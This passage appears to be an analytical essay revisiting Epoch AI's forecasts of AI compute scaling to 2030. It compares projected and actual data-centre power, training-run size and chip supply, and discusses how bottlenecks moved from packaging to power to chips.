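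The power estimate was much too low. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If it does, one company will have reached the 2030 figure three years early. AI data centres worldwide had about 43 GW by late 2026, according to the earlier rough estimate from Epoch AI's database. If 70 percent of that was in the United States, the country had already reached the 30 GW that Epoch AI expected in 2030.

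Epoch AI based its growth rate on the plans and forecasts of utilities and analysts, and warned that this made its result conservative. It also wrote that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power if it planned three to five years ahead. Companies later did pay to get power sooner, and they used on-site generators in place of grid connections.

The main forecast has done better. Epoch AI assumed that training runs would grow about fourfold a year, so a run of 2e29 operations at the end of 2030 implies one of about 8e26 at the end of 2026. OpenAI's Abilene site can perform about 1e21 operations a second. If it ran for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed, it could complete a run of about 3.5e27, more than four times the size required. The hardware is therefore ahead of schedule, but training runs may not be, since OpenAI may prefer to use the site for other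 work.

By early 2026, Wei's customers and Dylan Patel were naming chips, not power, as the main constraint. Chips were no scarcer than Epoch AI had expected. The limits on both chips and power had risen, but the limit on power had risen more. Epoch AI's central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for one training run by 2030. Chipmakers had sold 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, and a run using 100 million would need 13 percent of it.

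Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Dylan Patel in March 2026, said that the bottleneck seemed to change every year: packaging a couple of years earlier, then power, and now chips. One reading is that none of these limits was ever hard, and that the industry removes each one soon after people start to worry about it. If so, any forecast based on the current shortage would be unreliable.

Dylan Patel offered a different explanation. Packaging, power and data centres were all quicker to expand than chip production, so companies solved those problems first and were then limited by chip production. Amazon, for example, has built data centres in as little as eight months, far less than a fab takes. He also said chipmakers had no more capacity to move from phones and computers to AI, although his own firm's figures for TSMC suggest some remains.

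A series of real limits can look like a series of false alarms. Suppose that packaging lines can handle 10 GW of chips a year, power companies can supply 15 GW, and chip factories can produce 20 GW. Output is 10 GW, and people complain about packaging. If packaging capacity triples to 30 GW, output rises only to 15 GW, and people complain about power instead. If the power supply then doubles to 30 GW, output rises only to 20 GW, the most the chip factories can produce. Each shortage was real, but ending it raised output by less than the capacity added.

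If limits are generally soft, compute should keep growing at about the same rate whatever is in short supply. If companies solve the quick problems first, each new bottleneck should take longer to remove, and growth should eventually slow. The order of bottlenecks so far fits the second explanation, because small gas turbines take up to two years and chip factories take longer. ASML's machines, which Dylan Patel expects to be the main limit from 2028 or 2029, depend on suppliers that are even slower.

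Growth in AI chip sales has also slowed since the surge of 2023, but that is weak evidence because few industries could have sustained that pace. Compute more than doubled each year despite all three shortages.

Over shorter periods the limits have been much firmer, as Google found when it asked TSMC for more chips for 2026. Forecasters who named a bottleneck were usually right about what was scarce at the time. They went wrong when they assumed it would still be the main constraint several years later, after suppliers had time to respond.
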